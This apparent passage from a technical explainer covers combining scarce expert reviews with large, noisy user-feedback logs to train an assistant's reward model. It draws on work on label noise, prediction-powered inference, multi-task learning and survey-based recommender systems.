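The theory covers fixed datasets, so it doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing new answers. Im and Li expect the theory to hold when each pair has its own chance of being flipped, with ε as the average. That seems safe only if the chance doesn't depend on the pair's content.

### A hundred random labels for every correct one

Optimism about noisy data is often based on an older set of experiments. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) mixed correctly labelled images with many more randomly labelled ones, and trained networks on the mixture without marking which labels were correct.

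| Images | Random labels per correct label | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 91% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet photographs | 5 | 70% (right class among the top five guesses) |

A network can learn digits from mostly random labels because the correct label is still the most common one. A random label is right one time in ten, so among 101 images of a seven, with one labeled correctly and 100 labeled at random, about 11 carry the label "seven" and about 10 carry each of the other labels. With enough images, a network can detect the difference.

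The network needed more correct labels as the share of random ones grew. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, it needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random ones for each, and 10,000 when there were 50. The discount formula predicts this pattern. With two classes, adding α random labels for each of *n* correct ones makes the signal 1 + α times weaker and the dataset 1 + α times larger, so the mixture is worth *n*/(1 + α) clean labels. By that formula, the two datasets are worth almost the same, 182 and 196 clean labels. The constants are different with ten classes, and Rolnick and colleagues found that the number of correct labels needed grew slightly faster than the ratio of random to correct labels.

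The paper's ratio of 100 to 1 isn't comparable to the assistant's 500 to 1. The paper's random labels contained no information, whereas a log of a million labels with 40% wrong is equivalent to 200,000 correct labels mixed with 800,000 coin flips, a ratio of four to one. The developers also know which 2,000 labels came from experts and can treat them differently.

The team tried several kinds of noise:

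- Errors that favoured particular wrong digits did little damage at 20 noisy labels per correct one, provided the correct label stayed the most likely by a small margin.
- Randomly labelled photographs of things outside the ten classes did about half as much harm as mislabelled photographs from within them.
- Images of pure static did no noticeable harm.

Larger batches also helped, because the updates from random labels roughly cancel when averaged over many examples. This fits Cursor's experience that its noisy signal from code edits needs large batches.

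In these experiments, though, the chance of a wrong label never depended on the particular image, whereas users are often more likely to mislabel some answers than others.

### Where the errors fall

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) shows that when errors are spread evenly over all classes, an ideal classifier keeps working until the noise rate reaches (*c* − 1)/*c*, where *c* is the number of classes. That limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. If all the errors in each class go to one particular wrong label, the limit is 50% regardless of the number of classes.

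When label errors depend on an example's content, no such threshold applies. Errors do the most damage on clear-cut examples, far from the true boundary between classes, because a cluster of wrong labels there creates a false boundary. In tests on artificial data with a small neural network, such errors significantly lowered accuracy when only 10% to 20% of the labels were wrong.

Similarly, in the medical-records example, the rates given earlier make 76% of the labels on that topic wrong, well past the limit of 50%. But the topic is only a tenth of the log, so it adds less than eight points to the overall noise rate. A developer who measured an overall noise rate of 25% and looked it up in the table above would expect the log to be quite useful, and would be wrong about refusals. WildReward shows that this can happen with real data, since relabelling just 572 complaints about refusals changed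 which answers the reward model preferred.

Methods for handling noisy labels do not reliably solve the problem. Oyen and colleagues tested four of them on small photographs with 40% of the labels wrong. When the wrong labels for each class came from two other classes, MixUp's accuracy was 86% if the errors were independent of the image and 78% if they depended on it. For CleanLab, which removes suspicious labels, the figures were 86% and 84%. With 20% of the labels wrong, the type of error made little difference to any method. The large effects came from the artificial data, so the study is weaker evidence that content-dependent noise is usually harmful than that it can be.

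### The ceiling on biased data

An estimate with a small systematic error may still be worth including if the unbiased one is imprecise. Suppose the developers want to know how often the assistant's answers are good. The reviews give an unbiased estimate with sampling variance *v*. The log gives an estimate with a much smaller sampling variance *u*, but it is off by a bias *b*. If the developers average the two, with weight *w* on the log, the expected squared error is

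$$(1-w)^2v+w^2(b^2+u)$$

provided the two estimates are independent. The first term falls as *w* rises and the second grows. The sum is lowest at

$$w^*=\frac{v}{v+b^2+u}$$

Suppose the true rate is 50% and the log gives an estimate of 55%. With 2,000 reviews, *v* is 0.25/2,000, or 0.000125, for a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The squared bias is 0.0025, which is 20 times *v*, and *u* is negligible. The best weight on the log is therefore about 1/21, or 4.8%, which means each review should count as much as 10,000 logged exchanges.

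Even at this ideal weight, the log is worth only 100 reviews, because a sample of that size would also have a variance of 0.0025 (0.25/100). The first 900 exchanges are worth 90 reviews, and the other 999,100 add ten more.

| Bias of the log | Best weight on the log | Value of the log, in reviews | Squared error after simple pooling (reviews alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 55% | 2,494 | 0.8 |
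| 2 points | 24% | 625 | 3.2 |
| 5 points | 4.8% | 100 | 20 |
| 10 points | 1.2% | 25 | 80 |

Simple pooling treats all 1,002,000 labels alike, so the log gets 99.8% of the weight. If the log has a five-point bias, the pooled estimate has about 20 times the squared error of an estimate from the reviews alone. Even giving the log a 10% weight would be slightly worse than leaving it out. These figures apply to estimating one rate, but for the same reason, the loss weights in a shared model need care when one source is so much larger.

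But the developers don't know *b*. The obvious estimate is the log's average minus the reviews' average. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* that this difference has variance *u* + *v* when the two averages are independent. The bias is therefore at least as hard to estimate as the satisfaction rate. Subtracting the estimated bias from the log's average doesn't help either, because the result is just the reviews' average.

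Oberst and colleagues simulated several methods that estimate the bias and then choose the weight. Each method did worse than the unbiased estimate alone at some level of bias. In a simulation where both sources had the same variance, the simplest method helped only when the bias was below about twice the standard error of the unbiased estimate. Most methods did the most harm when the bias was three to five times the standard error, which is enough to matter but not always enough to be recognised.

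The assistant's five-point bias is about 4.5 standard errors, so it falls in that range. If the developers knew the size of the bias, the best weight would reduce their squared error by 5%. If they estimate the bias from the same 2,000 reviews and use that estimate in the formula, their squared error rises by about 15% on average, assuming normally distributed sampling errors. They would do better to ignore the log's average unless they can use it in another way.

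### Prediction-powered inference

The calculation above used only two averages. But each reviewed exchange also has a logged label, so the developers can see how the two labels vary together. Prediction-powered inference uses this extra information. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. In Fiedler's test of model judges, it was more stable than an error table.

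Suppose experts approve 52% of the reviewed answers. The log labels 57% of those same answers as good, but only 55% of all answers. The random sample of reviews evidently happened to include somewhat better-received answers than usual, so 52% is probably a little high. The developers can lower it by part of the two-point difference. If they use half, their estimate is 51%. In symbols,

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{\text{reviews}}+\lambda\left(\bar F_{\text{log}}-\bar F_{\text{reviews}}\right)$$

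where *Y* is the expert's verdict, *F* is the logged label and λ controls the size of the adjustment. Any bias in the log affects both of the *F* averages equally and cancels, as long as the developers chose the reviewed exchanges at random.

The original method used λ = 1. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this can be less precise than using the trusted labels alone, which happens when the variance of *F* is more than twice its covariance with *Y*. *PPI++* (2023) therefore added the adjustable λ. Its best value is close to the covariance divided by the variance of *F*, and the resulting variance is

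$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

for *n* reviews and *N* other exchanges, where ρ is the correlation between the expert's verdict and the logged label. When the log is very large, *n* reviews do the work of *n*/(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation between verdict and logged label | What 2,000 reviews are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,080 |
| 0.5 | 2,670 |
| 0.7 | 3,920 |
| 0.9 | 10,500 |

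In the error table from the discussion of label correction, the log labels 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones as good. If half of all answers are good, the log's rate is 55%, which matches the five-point bias above, and the correlation is about 0.5. The log is worth at most 100 reviews as a biased average, but about 670 when the developers compare labels exchange by exchange.

The result is less encouraging in the first row of the table, where random errors at a rate of 40% produce a correlation of 0.2 when half the answers are good. A million such labels are worth 40,000 clean ones to a developer who knows that the errors are random and how common they are. A developer who has to learn about the errors from 2,000 reviews gains the equivalent of only about 80 clean labels. The first developer gains more by assuming the errors are random and occur at a known rate, which hardly anyone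 can assume about real user behaviour. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that, for two-valued labels like these, no other unbiased method based on the same predictions can do better in large samples.

Enlarging the log soon adds little. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that the gains level off once there are 10 to 20 times as many predictions as trusted labels. At a correlation of 0.5, a log of 40,000 exchanges would make the 2,000 reviews worth 2,625, and increasing it to a million would add only about 40 more. Improving the signal helps much more. If the developers trained a model to predict the expert's verdict from the user's behaviour and the text of the exchange, and this raised the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7, they would save about 940 further reviews, or 235 hours of expert time.

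If they have to train that model on the same reviews, they can't use its predictions on those reviews to check it fairly. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) develops a version for this situation that gives more precise results than setting aside a fixed part of the trusted labels for training.

### When the correction helps

The corrected estimates have performed well on real data. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared translation systems for which human scores already existed, then hid most of those scores. One language-model judge, used without correction, gave very narrow 95% confidence intervals that contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining the same judge with a small number of human scores raised this to close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from the human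 scores alone.

The saving varies widely between tasks. For a study of blood pressure, Chen and colleagues calculated that predictions from age, weight and similar data would reduce the number of patients to measure from 187 to 142. In a study of skin images, the best predictions reduced the number of laboratory-confirmed labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. That model was fairly good at ranking images by risk, but only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and the squared correlation between predictions and labels was below 0.05. The assistant's developers should expect the same difficulty with rare, serious failures, where a signal that helps find them may still save very few reviews when the aim is to count them.

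Small samples are another problem, because the developers also have to estimate λ. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that for normally distributed data, the tuned method beats the reviews alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). With 2,000 reviews the threshold is 0.02, which almost any useful signal will exceed, but with 40 reviews of a single topic it is 0.16, and some signals will fall short. Using the same reviews to choose λ and to calculate the uncertainty also makes confidence intervals too narrow. The developers can fix this by splitting the reviews in half, choosing λ on each half and applying it to the other, and averaging the results, but this raises the threshold for 40 reviews to 0.24.

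A single λ for the whole log can also be wrong for part of it. In the medical-records topic, approval is a sign of a bad answer, so the correlation is negative, about −0.36. Developers can still use approval there by giving λ a negative value, but only if they treat that topic separately. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* notes that letting λ differ between groups can make estimates more precise.

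The same correction can in principle be used in training. The developers would calculate the loss on the log, then use the reviewed exchanges to measure how much it changes when expert verdicts replace the logged labels. But while 2,000 reviews are enough to correct one average, they may be far too few to correct everything a reward model learns.

### Where the next review should go

Reviews are most useful where the log predicts the expert's verdict badly. *Stratified sampling* divides the log into groups and samples each one separately. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the developers should make the number of reviews in each group proportional to

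$$W_h\,S_h$$

where *W* is the group's share of the log and *S* is the standard deviation of the part of the verdict that the logged label can't predict. A group deserves more reviews if it is large or if the log is uninformative about it.

Suppose 1,000 of the assistant's 2,000 reviews are left, and a pilot suggests that *S* is 0.2 for routine questions and 0.4 for specialist advice and refusals.

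| | Share of log | *S* | In proportion to the log | Best for the overall rate | At least 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 75% | 0.2 | 750 | 600 | 522 |
| Specialist advice | 20% | 0.4 | 200 | 320 | 278 |
| Refusals | 5% | 0.4 | 50 | 80 | 200 |
| Standard error, overall | | | 0.84 points | 0.79 points | 0.83 points |
| Standard error, refusals | | | 5.7 points | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |

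The allocation that is best for estimating the overall rate improves only slightly on proportional sampling. Setting a minimum of 200 reviews per group makes the overall estimate a little less precise but reduces the standard error for refusals from 4.5 points to 2.8. This minimum is probably the better choice for training, because a small group with consistently wrong labels can do damage out of proportion to its share of the log.

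Disagreement between signals can further narrow down which cases to review. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) considers a company that wants to know whether a new classifier is worse than the old one. When both give the same output, they are both right or both wrong, so a human label can't affect the comparison. Labelling only a sample of the disagreements took a median of 327 labels to reach a verdict, compared with 2,906 when labelling at random.

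This guarantee doesn't extend to judgements of chat quality, but the assistant's developers could use the idea to choose between two rules for labelling complaints. In 600,000 written replies, the stricter rule described earlier finds about 102,000 complaints and the broader one about 218,000. If the broader rule includes everything the stricter one finds, they disagree on 116,000 replies, or 19%. Suppose experts read 200 of these and side with the broader rule 40% of the time. The stricter rule is then about 3.9 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of 1.3. To reach the same precision by sampling at random from all 600,000 replies, experts would have to read about 1,070.

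Developers can also have a model judge every exchange and send experts a larger share of those where its verdict conflicts with the user's behaviour. These exchanges are more likely to have a wrong label, but sampling them more heavily means that any average of the experts' verdicts has to be weighted. If a disputed exchange has a 3% chance of review and an undisputed one 0.5%, each review of an undisputed exchange has to count six times as much.

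Some of the exchanges on which every signal agrees still need review. A model trained on the log may have learned the users' mistakes, and its predictions will then match their mistaken reactions to refusals that experts would approve. Only a random check of these exchanges can reveal such errors.

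## Training on both kinds of feedback at once

The methods described so far treat a logged label as an imperfect measurement of the expert's verdict. Developers can instead train one model to predict both what an expert would think of an answer and what a user would do with it. The million exchanges then help train the parts of the model that both predictions use, while the experts' reviews determine what counts as a good answer.

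### One network with several outputs

A multi-task reward model has a *shared body*, usually a language model that turns a conversation into a long list of numbers, and a small *output head* for each signal. The assistant's developers might use one head for the expert's verdict and another for whether the user copied the answer. Each exchange trains only the heads for which it has a label. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Advances and Challenges of Multi-task Learning Method in Recommender Systems*, write the general training objective as a weighted sum of one loss per task. With one signal of each kind, it becomes

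$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{explicit}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{implicit}}$$

Each term is an average over the examples that have that label, and λ controls how strongly the log affects the shared body.

Large recommenders commonly use this layout. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) describes a YouTube model that predicts clicks, saves and dismissals as separate tasks. It passes the predictions to a smaller policy, which makes decisions such as whether to send a notification. The shopping-search model in *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026) has shared lower layers, followed by separate branches for how well a product matches the query and how shoppers respond to it.

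The log can improve the explicit head's predictions even though it never trains that head. To predict complaints, the body has to learn to recognise answers that miss the question or contradict themselves. The explicit head can then use those features, and 2,000 reviews may be enough to learn how much each feature matters to an expert, though they would not be enough to learn the features from scratch.

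The explicit head should make the final decision, because the implicit head also learns to predict users' mistakes. Suppose the explicit head scores a correct refusal to share medical records at 0.6 and an answer that shares them at 0.4, while the implicit head scores the two at 0.2 and 0.6. Averaging the heads puts the harmful answer ahead, 0.5 to 0.4, whereas the explicit head alone ranks the refusal first. Keeping the heads separate also avoids the limit on how much biased data can help, which applied when developers averaged the two kinds of label as if they measured the same thing. Bias in the log can still affect the explicit head, but only through the shared body.

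This works for a reward model because it can have a separate head for each signal. A policy has only one output, the text it generates, so if developers train it with DPO on pairs from both sources, adding the weighted losses is the same as pooling the pairs with weights. Developers can keep the sources distinct by starting each training prompt with a marker for its source and always using the expert marker after deployment.

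### Mixing the batches

Training proceeds in *batches*, small groups of examples that each produce one update. Suppose all 2,000 reviews go into training, and each batch contains 512 examples drawn at random from the combined data. The average batch has about one review, and 36% of batches have none. If the training code averages the loss over the whole batch, the reviews get 0.2% of the weight, which is equivalent to setting λ to 500. If the code averages each signal separately, the balance is right, but the explicit part of most updates depends on one or two reviews.

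The obvious fix, reserving a quarter of each batch for reviews, can cause overfitting. Each batch then contains 128 reviews and 384 logged exchanges. One pass through the log takes about 2,600 batches, so the model sees each of the 2,000 reviews about 167 times. A large network can memorise the verdicts well before that. Its loss on the training reviews approaches zero, while its accuracy on new ones stops improving or gets worse.

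Reserving places for reviews also changes the weights. A plain average over this batch is equivalent to λ = 3, because the batch contains three logged exchanges for every review. To get λ = 0.2, the developers would have to weight each logged exchange one-fifteenth as much as a review.

Several remedies reduce memorisation, and developers can combine them:

- **Include fewer reviews in each batch.** With 16 reviews and 496 exchanges, the model sees each review about 16 times per pass. The explicit part of each update is noisier, but averaging it over several batches helps.
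- **Use less of the log.** With a quarter of each batch still reserved for reviews, a random 100,000 exchanges would bring the repetitions down to about 17.
- **Stop early.** Developers can check accuracy on held-out reviews during training and keep the version that did best.
- **Limit what the reviews can change.** If they train only a small head, or a small set of added parameters, the model has less room to memorise them.
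- **Get more from each review.** The expert's corrected answer is a second labelled example, so 2,000 reviews can supply up to 4,000 labelled answers.

Repeating rare examples a moderate number of times can help. In *Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (2018), Ma, Zhao and colleagues predicted which clicks on the shopping site Taobao would lead to a purchase. They measured *AUC*, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. Copying the rare purchases in the training data raised AUC from 66.0% to 67.2%. They tried copying rates only from two to ten and noted that the method is sensitive to the rate.

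### Choosing λ

The most direct way to choose λ is to train the model with several values and compare how well the resulting models predict held-out reviews. The values should include zero, which ignores the log. Performance on logged behaviour is a poor guide, because a higher λ will usually improve it whether or not the model gets better at predicting expert verdicts.

The effects of small differences in λ will be hard to detect. If the developers hold out 400 reviews and the model is right about 80% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of two percentage points. Comparing two models on the same reviews is somewhat more precise. If one model is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the reviews, the standard error of the gap in accuracy is about 1.6 points. It is therefore sensible to start with a coarse set of values, such as 0, 0.1 and 1.

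*Uncertainty weighting*, which Kendall, Gal and Cipolla proposed in 2018 for image tasks, sets the weights during training. In one common form, each task *k* has a learned noise level σ, and training minimises

$$\sum_k\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_k}{2\sigma_k^2}+\log\sigma_k\right)$$

For a given loss 𝓛, the best σ² equals 𝓛, so each task gets a weight of 1/(2𝓛). If the explicit loss is 0.5 and the implicit loss is 0.65, the weights are 1 and about 0.77.

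This method is risky for the assistant because it gives more weight to signals that are easy to predict, and feedback from users who consistently punish correct refusals is easy to predict. Memorisation also distorts the weights. If the loss on the training reviews falls to 0.01, the explicit weight rises to 50, and training concentrates on reviews the model has already memorised. Testing a few fixed values of λ on held-out reviews avoids both problems.

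### Conflicting gradients

The two signals sometimes require conflicting changes to the shared body, and a single λ can't prevent this. Each loss has a *gradient*, treated here as the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce that loss (strictly, it points the opposite way). In a model with only two parameters, the explicit gradient might be (1, 0) and the implicit gradient (−1, 1). With λ = 1 they add up to (0, 1), so the model makes no progress on the reviews.

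*Gradient projection* removes the conflicting part. When the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, meaning that their dot product is negative, the implicit gradient becomes

$$g_i'=g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_e}{\lVert g_e\rVert^2}\,g_e$$

In the example, the dot product is −1, so the formula adds (1, 0) to (−1, 1), which gives (0, 1). Adding the unchanged explicit gradient gives an update of (1, 1). This one-sided version protects the explicit task. PCGrad, a method from 2020, treats the tasks equally and projects each gradient against the other, which also reduces the explicit gradient to (0.5, 0.5). Progress in the table is the dot product of the update with each task's original gradient.

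| Method | Update | Progress on reviews | Progress on log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews only | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Two-sided projection | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| One-sided projection | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

One-sided projection suits the assistant because its developers value the log only for predicting expert verdicts. But the protection depends on the explicit gradient, which comes from the few reviews in the current batch. If refusals make up 5% of the reviews, a batch with 16 reviews has no refusals 44% of the time. The log's gradient can then push the model towards punishing refusals without conflicting with the explicit gradient, so projection doesn't correct it. Projection also protects performance only on the training reviews, so it helps little once the model has memorised them.

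### How much of the network to share

Developers can also reduce conflict by sharing less of the network. In *Pairwise Ranking Loss for Multi-Task Learning in Recommender Systems*, Durmus, Aldemir and colleagues (2024) describe three common designs. In the simplest, every task uses the same network body. This limits *overfitting* (learning quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere) but assumes the same features are useful for every task.

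*Multi-gate mixture-of-experts* (MMoE) replaces part of the body with several parallel subnetworks, confusingly called experts. Each task has its own *gate*, which chooses how to mix their outputs for a given input:

$$h_k(x)=\sum_m g_{k,m}(x)\,E_m(x)$$

Here *E* is the output of subnetwork *m*, and *g* is the weight that task *k* gives it. For a refusal, the gate for expert verdicts could rely on a subnetwork that detects dangerous requests, while the gate for copying relies on one that detects useful text. MMoE is designed for tasks that partly overlap and have enough data to train their own gates, and it is doubtful that 2,000 reviews are enough. *Progressive layered extraction* (PLE) keeps shared subnetworks but also reserves some for each task, so training on the log can't overwrite those reserved for the reviews.

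Durmus and colleagues compared the three on shopping data from AliExpress, where about one product view in 2,000 led to a purchase. The table shows AUC with the standard loss.

| Design | US clicks | US purchases | French clicks | French purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 70.9% | 62.2% | 72.7% | 63.9% |
| MMoE | 71.2% | 62.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| PLE | 71.1% | 62.4% | 72.9% | 64.1% |

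The more elaborate designs did slightly better, by 0.4 points at most, and the comparison has no error ranges. The study also has some puzzling results, including an AUC of 40.7% for MMoE's purchase predictions on Taobao data, which is worse than guessing. Ma and colleagues reached 65.3% with a different model on a Taobao dataset of almost the same size. *An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction* (O'Brien and Liu, 2021) used plentiful ad clicks at Twitter to help predict rare app installations, and several designs brought similar gains. The choice of design therefore seems to matter less than whether the two signals are related.

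### Chained predictions

Some signals occur in a fixed order. A shopper can't buy a recommended product without first clicking on it, so Ma and colleagues built this order into their model, ESMM:

$$P(\text{click and purchase})=P(\text{click})\times P(\text{purchase}\mid\text{click})$$

One network predicts the probability that a shopper clicks on a product, and another predicts the probability that a shopper who clicks then buys it. The two networks share their lowest layer. Training compares the first probability with whether the shopper clicked, and the two probabilities multiplied together with whether the shopper both clicked and bought. Both comparisons use every product shown, whereas a conventional purchase model learns only from clicked products. In the paper's public dataset, shoppers clicked on 3.4 million of the 84 million products shown, and only 18,000 of those clicks led to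 a purchase.

ESMM raised AUC for purchases after a click from 66.0% to 68.6%. Without the shared layer it still reached 68.3%, so most of this gain came from the chain. The shared layer helped more with predicting a click and purchase together, raising AUC from 64.4% to 65.3%.

*Large-scale Causal Approaches to Debiasing Post-click Conversion Rate Estimation with Multi-task Learning* (2019) proves by counterexample that the chain doesn't always eliminate the bias from learning only about clicked products, although Ma and colleagues wrote that it does. People tend to click on products they are inclined to buy, so purchases after a click don't show what would have happened if people had clicked on the other products. *Entire Space Counterfactual Learning for Reliable Content Recommendations* (2022) measures this bias in ESMM and reports that an added correction substantially reduces it.

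The formula resembles the model of copying as satisfaction multiplied by propensity, but the shopping log records both clicks and purchases, so the data can separate the two factors. A chain would also suit a coding assistant whose log records whether a programmer accepted a suggestion and whether the code was still there a week later. It would be wrong for expert verdicts, because an expert can approve an answer that nobody copied.

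### Early experiments with explicit feedback

Hadash and colleagues linked the choice of a film more loosely to the rating that follows. Their model represents each user and film as a list of numbers. It uses these lists to predict what the user will choose, then adjusts the film's list to reflect how the film might seem after watching, and passes both lists through another layer to predict the rating. They tested how often the last film a user had rated appeared among the model's top ten suggestions.

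| Training | MovieLens films | Yelp businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| Choices and ratings, same representation | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Choices and ratings, adjusted representation | 12.4% | 4.0% |

Ratings helped predict choices, especially when the model accounted for the difference between wanting to watch a film and liking it afterwards. The assistant's developers want to do the reverse and predict explicit feedback from behaviour. Explicit feedback also wasn't rare in these datasets, since every interaction came with a rating.

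Explicit feedback was much rarer in the news app that Wu, Wu and colleagues studied in *FeedRec* (2021). In about a month, 10,000 users produced 26 million skips and 493,000 clicks, but only 17,073 dislikes and 2,764 shares, which the researchers classed as explicit feedback. FeedRec uses the shares and dislikes as inputs, not as prediction targets, to identify which of a user's earlier clicks and skips reflect real interests. If someone shared an article about a football team, the model gives more weight to that person's clicks on similar articles.

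FeedRec's AUC for predicting clicks was 66.1%, compared with 63.3% for the best of nine earlier methods. The articles it ranked highest also had a higher rate of shares and a lower rate of dislikes. Removing shares or dislikes from the inputs made only a small difference, probably because most users had few of them. Wu and colleagues also trained the model to predict whether users finished an article and how long they spent on it. The best weights for these extra losses were 0.2 and 0.15, relative to 1 for clicks, and higher weights made click predictions worse.

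### Recommenders that learn from surveys

Video platforms now collect explicit feedback by asking viewers short questions, and they face much the same imbalance as the assistant's developers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the Chinese platform Kuaishou shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views and that viewers respond to under 2% of the surveys, which is less than one response per 10,000 views.

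Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model built on top of the main recommender and trained on survey answers. The survey asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the responses to correct for who was asked and who replied. The small model takes the main recommender's predictions of many kinds of behaviour, along with some additional features, and learns to predict whether the viewer would give a favourable answer. The main ranking system then uses this prediction as one of its inputs, promoting videos with high predicted interest and demoting those with low predicted interest.

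| Measure | Earlier rule of thumb | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

In a randomised test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These are large effects for a mature product. However, the table compares the survey model with a simple rule, and the survey model also had newly designed features, so the benefit of the survey answers can't be separated from that of the new features.

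The choice of question matters as well. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, tested whether answers to three survey questions on a large video feed improved predictions of who would return the next day. Answers about how likely people were to come back for similar posts raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers about matching interests made no significant difference, even though Meta says ranking Reels with its interest model improved retention. Both results can be true, since a change in ranking affects every video a person sees, while this test used one answer about one video.

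Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict answers to the question about returning. The ranking system promotes a video if the predicted probability of a favourable answer is above 0.76, demotes it if below 0.38, and otherwise leaves its score unchanged. In a 14-day randomised test, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, but "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content by 1.4%.

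*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a TikTok model with a separate head to predict each possible survey answer, such as "I don't like it" or a complaint that a video is sexually suggestive. TikTok adds these predictions to the ranking score, each with its own weight, and uses inverse propensity weighting to correct for some users being more likely to answer than others. After launch, user reports fell by 1.8% and dislikes by 2.6%.

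Kuaishou's system, EASQ, comes closest to the joint training described above, and it takes the most care to keep behavioural data from drowning out the surveys. It uses *LoRA*, a technique that adds a small set of trainable parameters beside a larger network. If *h* is the main network's representation of a viewer and a video, and *h*_LoRA is the output of the added parameters, the two heads receive

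$$h_{\text{main}}=h+\text{stop}(h_{\text{LoRA}}),\qquad h_{\text{survey}}=\text{stop}(h)+h_{\text{LoRA}}$$

The stop function passes a value forward but blocks the gradient from flowing back. Each head can therefore use both representations, but the behavioural loss can't change the added parameters, and the survey head's loss can't change the main network.

A third loss transfers what the survey head has learned to the main output. It applies the DPO formula to pairs of videos that viewers judged differently in surveys, but replaces the frozen reference model with the survey head's score. The main output therefore learns slightly more from pairs in which the survey head also scores the viewer's preferred video higher. For example, if the main output scores two videos equally and the survey head scores the preferred one four times as high as the other, the pair gets a weight of 0.53 at β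 = 0.1, compared with 0.50 if the survey head had scored them equally.

Li and colleagues compared EASQ with three other ways of using the same kind of survey data. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of videos matched the survey answers, measured by *NDCG*. This score gives most credit for correct order near the top and is 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Method | First setting | Second setting |
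|---|---|---|
| Survey answers used to train the ordinary ranking output | 0.335 | 0.347 |
| Additional head for survey answers | 0.348 | 0.355 |
| SAQRec, which estimates the missing answers | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| EASQ | 0.373 | 0.378 |

Removing the LoRA parameters lowered EASQ's performance more than removing any other component. The best weight for the survey loss, λ, differed between the two settings, so a value that works in one product may not work in another. In a seven-day randomised test, satisfied survey answers rose by 0.9% in one setting and 0.5% in the other, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. The test compared EASQ with the existing recommender, so it doesn't measure how much the blocked gradients contributed.

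In all four systems, the survey prediction adjusts a ranking that still depends heavily on behaviour. That suits a video platform, which wants people to watch as well as be satisfied. The assistant's developers have more reason to base decisions on the explicit head's predictions. Their reviews can also catch mistakes in specialist answers that users wouldn't report in a survey.

### Reward models with several experts

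Mixtures of subnetworks can also help when people apply different standards within one dataset. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models for simulated robots on human comparisons of short movement sequences. A single reward model has to average the views of someone who values smooth movement and someone who values speed. PrefMoE has four subnetworks that each score the sequence, and a *router* that sets the weight of each score. An extra loss discourages the router from relying on only one subnetwork.

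The researchers then used each reward model to train robot policies. On six walking and running tasks, with labels from 100 people, the average score was 84.3 with PrefMoE and 77.4 with a single-subnetwork version of the same design. On five object-handling tasks, the average success rates were much closer, at 74.6% with PrefMoE and 73.4% with the single-subnetwork version, and PrefMoE did worse at opening a door (74.7% against 80.8%). Yuan and colleagues suggest that people agreed about what counted as success on these tasks, so there were no differing judgments for the router to separate. When the walking and running labels came from only ten people, PrefMoE had almost no advantage.

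Wrong labels also hurt its performance less. Each additional 10% of flipped labels lowered its average score by about 3.4 points, compared with 6.8 for the single subnetwork. Some of this advantage may come from size, because four subnetworks have more parameters than one.

PrefMoE would not by itself reconcile the expert reviews with the log, because its router's input includes the content being judged but not who judged it. If experts approve of a refusal and users complain about it, PrefMoE gets the same input both times and has to produce one score. Separate heads, or MMoE's separate gates, can give two different predictions for the same text. A router like PrefMoE's could still be useful inside the explicit head if the reviewers' standards differ, but 2,000 reviews may not be enough to train it.

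### Negative transfer

Joint training can make the explicit head worse than training on the reviews alone, which is called *negative transfer*. This can happen because the shared body has limited capacity and the log influences most of its features. If users respond mainly to length and formatting, the body may represent those in detail and lose distinctions that matter to experts, such as whether a cited law exists.

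Hadash and colleagues tested a different method for predicting choices on Yelp data. Adding ratings to a shared representation increased how often the right business appeared in the top ten from 2.0% to 2.1%, but lowered a measure that rewards placing it near the top of the list from 0.0071 to 0.0054. With the adjusted representation, that measure rose to 0.0077, so the problem was probably how the tasks shared the representation rather than the ratings themselves.

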